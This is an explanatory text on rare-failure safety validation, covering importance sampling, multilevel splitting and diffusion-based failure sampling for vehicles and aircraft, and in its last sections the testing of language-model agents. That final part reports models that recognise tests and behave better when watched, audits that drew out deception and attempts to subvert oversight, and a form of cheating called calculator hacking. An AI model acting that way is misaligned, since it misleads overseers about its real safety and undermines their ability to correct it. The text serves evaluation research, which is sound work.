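The pendulum can fall to either side, but the proposal tuned by the cross-entropy method pushed it only one way. The estimates were about 54% too low on average, yet they varied by only 5 percentage points between trials. A tester who repeated the whole procedure to check the result would have missed the error, because the new estimate would have been close to the old one.

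### Dense reinforcement learning

Crash rates in traffic are even harder to estimate, because any of many drivers can do something dangerous at any moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan, Nature, 2023) describes the best-known attempt. The method fills a simulated road with vehicles whose driving is modelled on real traffic data. At selected moments, a chosen vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre with a learned probability. The other vehicles drive normally, so most of the factors in the importance weight are exactly one.

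A neural network had to learn when to intervene, which was hard because of the curse of rarity described earlier. *Dense* reinforcement learning deals with this by deleting every moment in which no crash is possible within, say, the next second, and joining the rest together. In a preliminary test, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The network learned quickly from the remainder, while an identical network trained on all the data learned nothing.

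To get accurate estimates as well as many crashes, they gave the network the reward

−1[crash] · (p(x)/q(x)) · (p(x)/q_b(x))

where q is the proposal it is learning and q_b is a fixed proposal that generates the training runs. Averaged over those runs, this equals minus the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all crashes, so a higher reward means a lower variance. When they generated the training runs with the changing proposal instead, crashes became more and more frequent but the estimated crash rate was too low. The frequency of failures is a poor guide to the quality of a proposal, as in the example with the loss rate of 0.5.

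On a two-lane highway, the simulated car crashed in 1.58 of every ten million 400-metre drives in normal traffic. Plain sampling needed 190 million drives to estimate this rate to within 30%, and the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. At a roundabout, plain sampling needed 8.9 million drives and the trained traffic needed 3,760. The weights still varied a good deal, so the 91,000 highway drives contain about 290 crashes, whereas about 30 would be enough if every crash counted equally.

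Feng and colleagues claimed an overall speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Their counts of test drives don't include the simulations needed to train the traffic, but the same training can be used for many tests. The trained traffic also sped up the evaluation of a second driving program about 1,000 times without any adjustment. They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles around it.

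Follow-up work moved towards fitting the test to the car, because a proposal trained against one driving program can be inefficient for another with different weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. The idea of learning only from the moments that matter has held up better than the headline figure, which depends on how rare crashes are and how well the training goes.

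### Multilevel splitting

Another approach leaves the probabilities of the disturbances alone. *Multilevel splitting* breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common, and copies the runs that get furthest. It goes back to the 1950s, and its modern forms come under the name *sequential Monte Carlo*. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, set out the simplest version:

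1. Choose a measure of progress towards failure and a series of rising levels, the last of which is failure itself.
2. Start M runs and simulate each until it reaches the first level or the test ends. Save the state of every run that gets there.
3. Record the share that reached the level.
4. Draw M of the saved states at random, with repeats, and continue each with fresh random disturbances until it reaches the next level or the test ends.
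5. Repeat the third and fourth steps up to the last level, then multiply all the shares together.

In the lost-readings example, the obvious measure is the longest streak so far, with levels at two, three, four and five losses. About 16% of runs lose two in a row at some point. Each further loss then has a conditional probability of about 0.1:

P(fail) ≈ 0.161 · 0.101 · 0.095 · 0.094 ≈ 0.000145

If M is 1,000, every stage has around a hundred successes, and the relative variance is roughly

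Σ (1 − p(k)) / (p(k) · M) ≈ 33/1,000

where p(k) is the probability of passing stage k. The typical error is therefore about 18% after 4,000 runs, most of which start partway through the test. Plain sampling would probably produce no failure at all in 4,000 runs. The formula ignores the fact that copies of the same run share their past, so the real error is somewhat larger.

Splitting the estimate into stages saves more runs when the failure is rarer. By the same formula, measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million plain runs, but about 32,000 partial runs with six stages that each have a probability of one in ten. With two stages of one in a thousand each, it would take 400,000 partial runs.

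Splitting requires a simulator that can save a state and continue from it with new randomness. If the simulator accepts only complete sequences, a tester can use a random walk to vary the copies instead. In the example, the program would pick one reading, redraw it with the normal loss rate of 0.1, and keep the change only if the longest streak still reaches the current level. After enough changes, the copies are close to independent samples of the runs that reach that level. This version is often called *subset simulation*. Corso and colleagues note that splitting handles many variables better than methods that fit an explicit proposal, and that it has been used to test driving policies with many parameters.

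### When the levels mislead

If the levels are too far apart, few or no runs get through a stage. A tester can avoid this by ranking the runs and placing each level so that a fixed share of them passes. Choosing what to measure is harder, and spacing the levels automatically can't make up for a bad choice.

Suppose the tester in the example measured progress by the total number of lost readings. About 4% of runs lose five or more, but only one in 300 of those loses five in a row. Nearly all the difficulty would remain in the last stage, because the earlier stages would have selected runs with many scattered losses.

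The problem is worse when a system can fail in two ways and the levels describe only one of them. Suppose the controller also fails if it loses every second reading five times in a row, while the readings in between arrive. This adds about 7 in 100,000 to the failure probability, a third of the total. Runs approaching this failure have a longest streak of one, so splitting by streak length discards them at the first level. With 1,000 runs per stage, most attempts would miss this failure and give an estimate of about 0.000145 instead of 0.00022. Roughly one attempt in 14 would include such a failure in its first stage and give an estimate of about 0.001. The method is still unbiased, because the occasional large overestimate makes up for the many underestimates, but a tester who runs it a few times would most likely get consistent results that are a third too low.

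### Splitting in a wireless network

The network that López and Azarbahram studied fails much like the lost-readings example. A failure occurs when the delay in a service stays above its limit for five seconds in a row, or 100 time steps out of 1,200. Their measure of progress rises with the delay until the delay reaches the limit, and then with the time spent above the limit. They set the levels at a tenth of the limit, the limit, 2.5 seconds above the limit, and failure.

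A budget of five million time steps is enough for 4,167 complete runs, so the smallest nonzero estimate plain sampling can return is 2.4 in 10,000. Splitting produced estimates well below that. López and Azarbahram put its resolution at 10^-8 because each of the four stages has at least 100 attempts, but this is only a limit on how small an estimate the procedure can return.

Its accuracy depends on their rule for stopping. The program moves on once a stage has had at least 100 attempts and 20 successes, which directs most of the effort to the hardest stages. López had earlier called the resulting bias minor. The new paper derives its size: when the number of successes decides when to stop, both the relative bias and the relative variance of a stage are about

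(1 − p(k)) / 20

The estimate is biased upwards because sampling always stops just after a success. Over four difficult stages, it would be up to 20% too high on average, with a typical scatter of about 45%. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million, but a certification claim would need a target of more than 20 successes.

López and Azarbahram reused the saved states as starting points to test which of several recovery strategies was most likely to prevent a failure. Ordinary runs could hardly show this because they so rarely come close to failing. They also replaced the simulator with a diffusion model, a kind of generative AI, trained on 20,000 simulated runs, and obtained similar failure probabilities. For failures much rarer than one in 20,000, a training set of that size would contain few or no examples, so the model would have to infer the final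 stages of a failure from near misses.

### When each run is expensive

All these methods need thousands of runs. If a test has only a few inputs, a surrogate model can reduce that to hundreds. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, generated the images in a flight simulator, and counted every missed runway as a failure.

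Their method fits a Gaussian process to the results so far, which predicts the probability of failure for any pair of inputs. In each round it tests three new points:

- one where the prediction is most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions
- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing
- one drawn at random from the predicted failures, in proportion to their real probability

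The method found 571 failures in 999 tests, where plain sampling would have found about six. It estimated the failure probability at 0.58%, and the estimate stabilized after about 400 tests. The method needs only pass/fail results, so it also works where no robustness score exists.

The three choices depend on one another. With 90 tests on an artificial problem that had two separate failure regions, choosing only boundary points gave an error of 94%, because the method found one region and kept refining its edge. Choosing only uncertain points gave an error of 4.4%, and using all three choices together gave 3.6%.

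Moss and colleagues calculated the final probability from the surrogate's predictions on a 500-by-500 grid, without running the detector again. The result is the failure probability of the surrogate, and it leaves out any failure region that the 999 tests missed. Such gaps are small with two inputs, but neither the grid nor the surrogate would be practical with the 600 numbers of the crosswalk test. Xwing, the company developing the detector, was using the method to support its application for certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

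### Putting a guaranteed limit on the answer

An importance-sampling estimate usually comes with a margin of error calculated from the same weights, which is too small whenever the largest weights are missing from the sample. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit that holds for any finite number of runs. It requires a ceiling on the weights, which they get from a *defensive mixture*:

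q(x) = α · g(x) + (1 − α) · p(x)

A share α of the runs is drawn from a distribution g that concentrates on likely failures, and the rest are drawn from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half the runs come from the real distribution, W is 2.

A mixture of whole sequences also limits the variance caused by long horizons. In the test with 40 readings, drawing half the runs at a loss rate of 0.5 and half at 0.1 keeps the relative variance below about 6,200, instead of 36 million. The mixture reduces the harm from a poor proposal, but its relative variance can still be up to twice that of plain sampling.

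With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2 · V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7 · W · ln(2/β) / (3 · (N − 1))

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate and V the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. A good proposal makes V small, and the limit then approaches the truth in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

Dietrich and colleagues observed this faster rate in a test of adaptive cruise control, where 0.85% of starting conditions led to a crash. For a simulated quadrotor, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The true value was about 1.37%. In both tests the runs differed only in their starting conditions, and failures were common by aviation standards.

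For rarer failures, the last term of the formula increases the number of runs needed. At 95% confidence and with W = 2, it is about 17/N even if V is zero. Showing that a failure probability is below one in 10,000 would therefore take at least 172,000 runs, while plain sampling needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Importance sampling can estimate a very small probability with far fewer runs than plain sampling, but using this guarantee to certify a limit loses that saving.

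## Finding many kinds of failure instead of one

A company can use a failure probability to judge whether a system is safe enough, but engineers who want to improve the system also need to know the different ways it fails. For example, the controller from the discussion of multilevel splitting fails after five losses in a row and also after an alternating pattern of losses. The alternating pattern causes a third of its failures, so if an engineer finds and fixes only the unbroken streaks, the system still fails about seven times in 100,000.

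### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary to find the most likely failure, would probably find only one of the two kinds. Both need at least five losses, so their most likely sequences have the same probability and earn the same reward. Once the adversary can cause one kind, it gets the full reward by repeating that failure, while most changes to it produce a run that passes. The adversary therefore keeps producing near-copies of a single failure. This is called *mode collapse*. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and here each mode is a kind of failure.

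Drawing disturbances from a single bell curve makes a search more likely to find only one kind of failure. The cross-entropy method, for example, pushed a pendulum in only one direction. A bell curve centred between leftward and rightward pushes produces mostly weak pushes, which leave the pendulum upright, so the search finds more failures by favouring one side.

The 25 failures that Corso and colleagues found at a crosswalk, all caused by a pedestrian, are an example. In a second search, they rewarded each failure for being unlike the ones already found. They cut every trajectory into n pieces, took the average position in each piece, and compared two trajectories a and b by

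D(a, b) = (1/n) · Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

The new search also returned 25 failures. The pedestrian caused 15, but in four the leading car braked too little, and in six the second car came too close to the first. The formula measures distance on the road, though, so the same mistake a few metres further on also counts as a different failure.

Driving tests show the same pattern with other search methods. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, a 2026 comparison of three search tools, one tool quickly settled on six types of collision. A search for different kinds of conflict between vehicles found 9 to 12 collision types in every run.

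### The failure distribution

A tester can also try to sample failures in proportion to how often they would really occur, instead of rewarding variety. This means sampling from the *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model p(x) restricted to failing sequences and divided by P(fail) so that the probabilities add up to one. This distribution is also the ideal proposal for importance sampling, where it is used to calculate P(fail), but here the samples themselves are the goal. A hundred samples for the controller with two weaknesses would contain about 66 unbroken streaks and 33 alternating patterns, so an engineer would see both kinds and know which is more common.

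### Sampling failures with a Markov chain

A tester can sample this distribution without knowing P(fail). *Markov chain Monte Carlo* wanders from one failing sequence to the next:

1. Start with a failing sequence x.
2. Change it slightly at random to get x′, and simulate x′.
3. If x′ passes, stay at x. If it fails, move to x′ with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)).
4. Record the current sequence and go back to line 2.

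P(fail) cancels out of the ratio. In the lost-readings example, a change could flip one reading between lost and received. The chain then accepts an extra loss one time in nine, and always accepts one fewer loss if the run still fails. If such changes can connect all the failing sequences, the chain eventually visits each in proportion to its probability.

This can take a very long time. To get from an unbroken streak to an alternating pattern without passing the test, the chain has to go through a sequence with at least eight losses, which is 729 times less likely than one with five. Testers therefore run several chains from different starting points. But if the chains never move from one kind of failure to the other, the share of each kind in the results depends on where they started.

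With hundreds of continuous disturbances, exploring by small random changes is also slow. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which uses the slope of the probability to guide steps that can change every disturbance at once. It treats the current sequence as a ball on a landscape where likely failures lie in the valleys, gives the ball a random push, follows it for a while, and then accepts or rejects the sequence where it ends up.

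A pass/fail condition has no slope, so they replaced it with a penalty. The chain samples according to

log p(x) − Δ² / (2ε)

where Δ is the distance from failure, which is zero for a failing run. With ε = 0.1, a car that misses the pedestrian by half a metre has a penalty of 1.25, and one that misses by two metres has a penalty of 20. A larger ε gives the chain a gentler slope to follow but lets in more runs that pass.

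In the crosswalk test, 78% of the new chains' 20,000 samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% of random runs. Neighbouring samples in a chain resemble one another, so these 15,600 collisions give less information than the same number of independent ones would. They were still much more varied than those found by random testing and a Markov chain that did not use slopes, which were all due to sensor errors. The new chains also found collisions in which pedestrians changed course. For a pendulum with a neural controller, they found falls in both directions, with the most likely falls to one side.

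The method needs a simulator that can calculate how each disturbance affects the outcome. Delecki and colleagues wrote both the environment and the controller in a form that allowed this, but a tester can't do that with a black box.

### Training a diffusion model on less and less safe runs

A *diffusion model* is the kind of generative AI behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to an example in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. The network can then produce new examples from pure noise. Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion model can represent several separate kinds of example.

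The obvious training data would be failures, which the tester doesn't have. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, solve this by working towards failure in stages:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model p(x), simulate them and record their robustness.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce a sequence for any robustness value it receives as input.
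3. Set a threshold that the least safe 30% or 50% of the latest runs fall below.
4. Request new sequences with robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
5. Simulate these, record the robustness they really have, and add them to the collection.
6. Lower the threshold in the same way, retrain on the least safe runs collected so far, and go back to line 4. Stop when the threshold reaches failure.

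The robustness input lets the model use near misses to learn what a failure might look like. On a simple problem with two numbers, training took four rounds with this input and eight without it.

The method uses the disturbance model p(x) only for the first batch. It does not correct later samples with importance weights, so whether failures appear in their real proportions depends on how well the network generalises. Delecki and colleagues tested this by comparing the generated failures with 1,000 failures from random testing on each of five problems. Around each real failure, they drew a neighbourhood extending to the fifth-nearest other real failure. *Coverage* is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated failure. *Density* is higher when generated failures lie where real ones are common, and should be about one for a faithful sample.

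These are the results for the two largest problems, a lunar lander with 400 disturbances per run and an F-16 avoiding the ground with 1,200:

| Test | Method | Runs that failed | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.65 | 88% |
| Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 3% |
| Lander | Cross-entropy method | 0% | – | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.89 | 98% |
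| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.74 | 34% |

The lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million random runs, and collecting the real failures for comparison took two billion runs. Each method in the table had 100,000 runs. On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures more often than the diffusion model but covered almost none of the real failures. Low coverage is expected because the method is designed to find one likely failure, but an engineer who saw only its 91% failure rate might think it had explored the lander's weaknesses thoroughly.

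A high failure rate can be a sign that a method is missing the less common kinds of failure. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a car at a four-way junction with one other vehicle. When that vehicle came from the opposite side, the cross-entropy method caused collisions in 1.3% of runs and covered 48% of the real ones, while the diffusion model caused collisions in 0.5% of runs and covered 90%. To cover the less common kinds, a method has to try more sequences that might not fail.

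Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction from which the other vehicle could come. This helps because, according to *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), a single model learned almost entirely from vehicles coming from the opposite side, where failures are most frequent, and missed failures from the other directions.

Better training would only partly solve this. In random tests by Wang and colleagues, the car collided about 520 times as often with vehicles from the opposite side as with vehicles from its own side. If vehicles came equally often from all four directions, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 failures would contain only one or two of the rarest kind. Studying a rare but severe kind of failure therefore requires sampling it separately.

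Newer methods use similar models in different ways. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several proposals together and directs them towards failure regions they have covered poorly. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model for falsification and stops at the first failure, so using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee a varied set of failures.

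### A test on a commercial truck

Nearly all these experiments used simple driving software. Warner and colleagues, who include engineers at Torc Robotics, tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling on a commercial planner for autonomous trucks. The planner generates long paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, and has separate safety overrides. In the main test, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

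The errors follow bell curves centred on zero. Their standard deviation along the road is the one given earlier, which is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. Their sideways standard deviation is only 0.2 metres plus 0.00625 metres for every metre of sideways distance.

The Intelligent Driver Model, which drives the car in the crosswalk test, crashed in 40.1% of random runs in a comparison with the truck's planner. The planner never crashed in random testing. After training, the two search methods gave these results:

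| Method | Runs | Collisions | Average summed log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The table leaves out 1,000 training runs for each method. Adaptive stress testing also needed 15 preliminary trials of 300 runs each to choose its settings.

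The adversary's scoring strongly favoured causing a collision, even through very improbable errors. It lost 5,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for every metre between the vehicles at their closest. In the preliminary trials, raising the fixed penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. The diffusion model learns to imitate the errors in its training runs, which began as ordinary draws from the noise model. The errors it generates are closer to ordinary ones and more varied, and the truck copes with most of them.

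Limited training probably also kept the diffusion model's collision rate low on the truck. The model was trained on 100,000 simulations for the lander and the F-16, but running that many in the truck's simulator would take nearly eight weeks.

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion model's failures as more diverse, which agrees with the earlier experiments. But the truck test is weak evidence of this, because the model produced only nine collisions and the researchers report no measure of coverage.

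They classed four of the nine as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond its ability. The other five count as failures of the planner. This division is rough because the braking required rises as the gap closes, so a truck that brakes too late can also exceed the limit. On average, the trucks did so only 0.23 seconds before impact, and earlier braking might have prevented some of the four.

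Classifying collisions also matters for other search tools. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compared several generators by applying the same responsibility rules to their collisions. The paper's method produced collisions with a clearly responsible party 88.7% of the time, about twice as often as the best of the others.

The 2,000 random runs produced no collisions, which by the rule of three is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 0.15%, or three in every 2,000 runs. The diffusion model's rate of 3.1% is about 20 times that limit, so the model clearly made collisions more frequent, but the size of the increase is unknown because the true rate under random testing is unknown.

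The log-probabilities are hard to compare between runs of different lengths, because a run that stops at a collision adds up fewer steps. With the other vehicle 50 metres ahead, ordinary errors add about −1.9 per step, so a run that ends 100 steps sooner scores about 190 higher even if its errors are equally ordinary. Warner and colleagues say that the diffusion model's failures are about as likely as random runs, but the random runs lasted to the end of the simulation. Comparing the diffusion model with the adversary is sounder because both methods' runs stop at impact in the same manoeuvre. The adversary's errors are probably less likely than the diffusion model's, but the size of the difference is uncertain without the lengths of the runs.

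### Grouping the failures and replaying them

Nobody can read hundreds of error sequences and see what they have in common. Warner and colleagues used *principal component analysis*, which finds the pattern along which the sequences differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. A few scores, one per pattern, then summarise each sequence. They sorted 300 of the adversary's failures into groups with similar scores and converted the centre of each group back into an error sequence:

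typical sequence = average of all sequences + Σ score × pattern

They call the results "eigenfailures". There were three groups, which differed mainly in the errors along the road.

Averaging several failures can produce a sequence that doesn't cause a failure. For example, averaging pushes that topple a pendulum to the left with pushes that topple it to the right gives almost no push. Replaying the typical sequences was therefore important, and they caused collisions in every scenario tested, including some that differed from the original. They also exposed a flaw in the adversary, which added a rightward error that served no purpose before the leftward error that caused the collision.

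The summary is coarse, since three patterns covered only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Warner and colleagues also take large values in a pattern as a sign of when errors matter most. In their data, the large values came just before impact. But the patterns describe only differences among failures, so an error that every failure shares goes into the average and doesn't appear in any pattern. Changing the errors at one moment and replaying the run would be a more direct test.

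### Describing failures in words

Principal component analysis compares sequences moment by moment, so in the lost-readings example, losing readings 3 to 7 and losing readings 12 to 16 would look entirely different, although they are the same kind of failure. The description "at some point, five readings in a row are lost" covers both. Temporal logic, the formal language testers use for safety requirements, can express such descriptions.

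*Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sorted 10,000 simulated encounters between aircraft carrying ACAS X, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. The program builds a tree of yes/no questions such as "at some point, is an advisory active while the pilot is responding?" At each branch, it looks for a short question that separates the near mid-air collisions from the other encounters as cleanly as possible. The questions and answers along a path through the tree together describe the encounters at its end.

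Six of the resulting 16 groups contained near-collisions. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude and then turned back towards each other. ACAS X had issued no advisory when they crossed because they seemed to be separating safely. Another group contained only two encounters, in which one aircraft accelerated towards the other at the last moment. The engineers could treat the first group as a problem of when to alert and the second as a problem that hardly any system could solve.

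The trees classified 95.9% of new encounters correctly, though always answering "no collision" would be right 91.4% of the time. But because the trees learn from both passing and failing runs, they show what sets failures apart, which an analysis of failures alone can't do.

A description can also be used to generate new failures. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for descriptions directly, scoring each one by simulating random sequences of disturbances that fit it. A description scored well if the failures it produced were both frequent and likely. For a car turning left across traffic, one description was that the oncoming vehicle accelerates hard for the first 0.36 seconds. About 97% of the sequences that fit it led to a collision, compared with 0.8% when all disturbances were equally likely. When the oncoming vehicle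 started from the same place at twice the speed, the description was that its driver switches on a turn signal but drives straight on.

Each of these searches still returns only the best description, so it can end up finding only one kind of failure, as the adversary does. The tree avoids this problem, but it can only sort failures that another method has already found.

Once failures are grouped, a tester can compare search methods by how many groups each one finds. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, found up to 70% more groups than its competitors. These counts depend on how finely the tester divides the failures, and two groups may come from the same software fault.

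## AI agents that act through conversation and software

An AI agent built on a language model works through a task by calling tools to search the web, edit files, run programs and write to people or other agents. It reads each result before choosing its next action. The system under test is the model and the program that runs it. The environment is everything that responds to that system, including users, tools, files, websites and other agents. A disturbance is one such response, such as a search result, an error message or a user's change of mind.

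If a task takes 50 steps and each tool call can return ten different results, there are 10^50 possible disturbance sequences. A million computers, each simulating a billion runs per second, would need about 3 × 10^27 years to run them all. With four agents working side by side on such a task, the number of sequences rises to 10^200.

Ten results per step is a very coarse description. Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens can take 10^500 forms. Most of these are gibberish, but a tester can't safely treat the rest as one case whenever they share a meaning. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

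The agent itself adds randomness, because a language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated. An agent can therefore pass a thousand tests with the same disturbance sequence and then fail the next one. Angell et al. gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When the open model Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it drew tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

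### What is harder than in driving

Aircraft testers could build a disturbance model from radar recordings, but there is no agreed model of what users, websites and tools will send to an agent, and the choice of model affects the result. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) defined an artificial one. Their program draws a few numbers from bell curves and converts them into a prompt using a second language model's representations of words. It then applies subset simulation, the form of multilevel splitting that varies whole inputs. As few as 200 prompts were enough to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But the estimates varied substantially with the model that supplied the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

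Deception has no natural miss distance (a measure of how close a run came to failure) like the answer length in their example, because an agent that nearly lied to its user and one that never considered it may leave identical records of their actions. If testers can see inside the model, its internal signals can help. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses these signals to pick out partial answers that seem to be heading for a rare failure, and allocates more of the sampling budget to continuing them.

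Test runs can also take a long time. The diffusion model that learned to make an F-16 crash needed 100,000 simulations. If an agent takes an hour per task, that many runs would occupy one machine for about 11 years.

The last difficulty has no counterpart in ordinary driving software. A language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. If it suspects a test in a share a of the runs, then

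measured failure rate = a · (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) · (rate when it does not)

A model that suspects it is being tested in 90% of runs, and behaves perfectly in those runs, will appear ten times safer than it is. Testing can also make an agent appear less safe than it is, because an agent that believes the people in its environment are simulated may do things to them that it would not do to real people.

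### Letting one model play the environment

In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this testing. It uses three language models: the *target*, which is the system under test, an *auditor*, which plays the environment, and a *judge*. An audit runs like this:

1. A researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of the situation to test.
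2. The auditor writes the target's instructions, invents tools for it and sends the first message as its user.
3. The target replies or calls a tool, and the auditor makes up the tool's result.
4. The auditor carries on, or rolls the conversation back to an earlier point and tries a different message.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on a list of concerns, such as deception.

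Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user at the start of a manic episode. The auditor plays this user and tries to get the target to support destructive plans. If the target declines, the auditor goes back and takes another approach.

Returning to an earlier point in a test is easier here than in most simulators. When the auditor invents every tool result, the state of the test is just the text of the conversation, so the program only has to delete the later messages. If the test used real files or websites, the program would have to restore those as well.

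Retries make an audit more likely to find a failure. If the tested system fails in 5% of attempts and the auditor makes ten independent attempts, about 40% of audits will find at least one failure. That is useful for falsification, but the 40% figure greatly overstates how often a single conversation goes wrong. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists a setting that turns rollback off. Even with that setting, the failure rate would not be the one ordinary users see, because the auditor still chooses its messages to provoke a failure.

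Anthropic first applied Petri to 14 models with 111 seeds. The audits produced deception, attempts to subvert human oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviours. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the tests harder to recognise. The current version has an optional filter that scores the realism of the auditor's output, with a default minimum score of 0.6.

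The auditor explores widely around each seed, but someone still has to think of the seed. The auditor is also prone to mode collapse, because a language model asked for many variations on a scenario tends to repeat the same few.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) built *Bloom*, a companion tool for measuring one chosen behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios and reports how often and how severely it appears. The team used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the team's own ratings of transcripts and reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones the team had deliberately trained to misbehave. Such comparisons are informative because every model faces the same kind of scenarios. However, the frequencies describe behaviour in Bloom's invented scenarios, and nobody knows how common those scenarios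 are in practice.

### Using past conversations as the disturbance model

A company with many users can test a new model on recorded conversations instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour.

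The comparison covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test on deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

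Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model worked nearly as well as the simulation for GPT-5.4, the one release for which Williams and his co-authors fixed their predictions before looking at the results. This simpler forecast was more accurate in 9 of the 20 categories, and a preregistered test showed no overall advantage for the simulation. The simulation did better where behaviour changed, which is where testers most need a forecast.

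The worst prediction was for a kind of cheating the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own recorded conversations. Much of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that responded differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Using real conversations largely solves the problem of choosing p(x), but the simulator f still has to reproduce how the tools respond.

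The models also suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use. But the main experiments cover a single answer each, so they provide little evidence about failures that develop over 50 steps. OpenAI and other companies also generally can't share private conversations with outside testers. Williams and his co-authors repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and got weaker but still informative predictions.

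### How judge errors hide rare failures

A simulator can measure whether two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, but deciding whether an agent deceived its user requires interpretation. Language models judge thousands of transcripts for this purpose, and their mistakes matter most when failures are rare.

Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of runs. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. In 100,000 runs:

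| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Good runs | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are real failures. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would report a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

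Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is right. But the correction depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the tester believes it is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and if the tester believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 good runs checked by hand.

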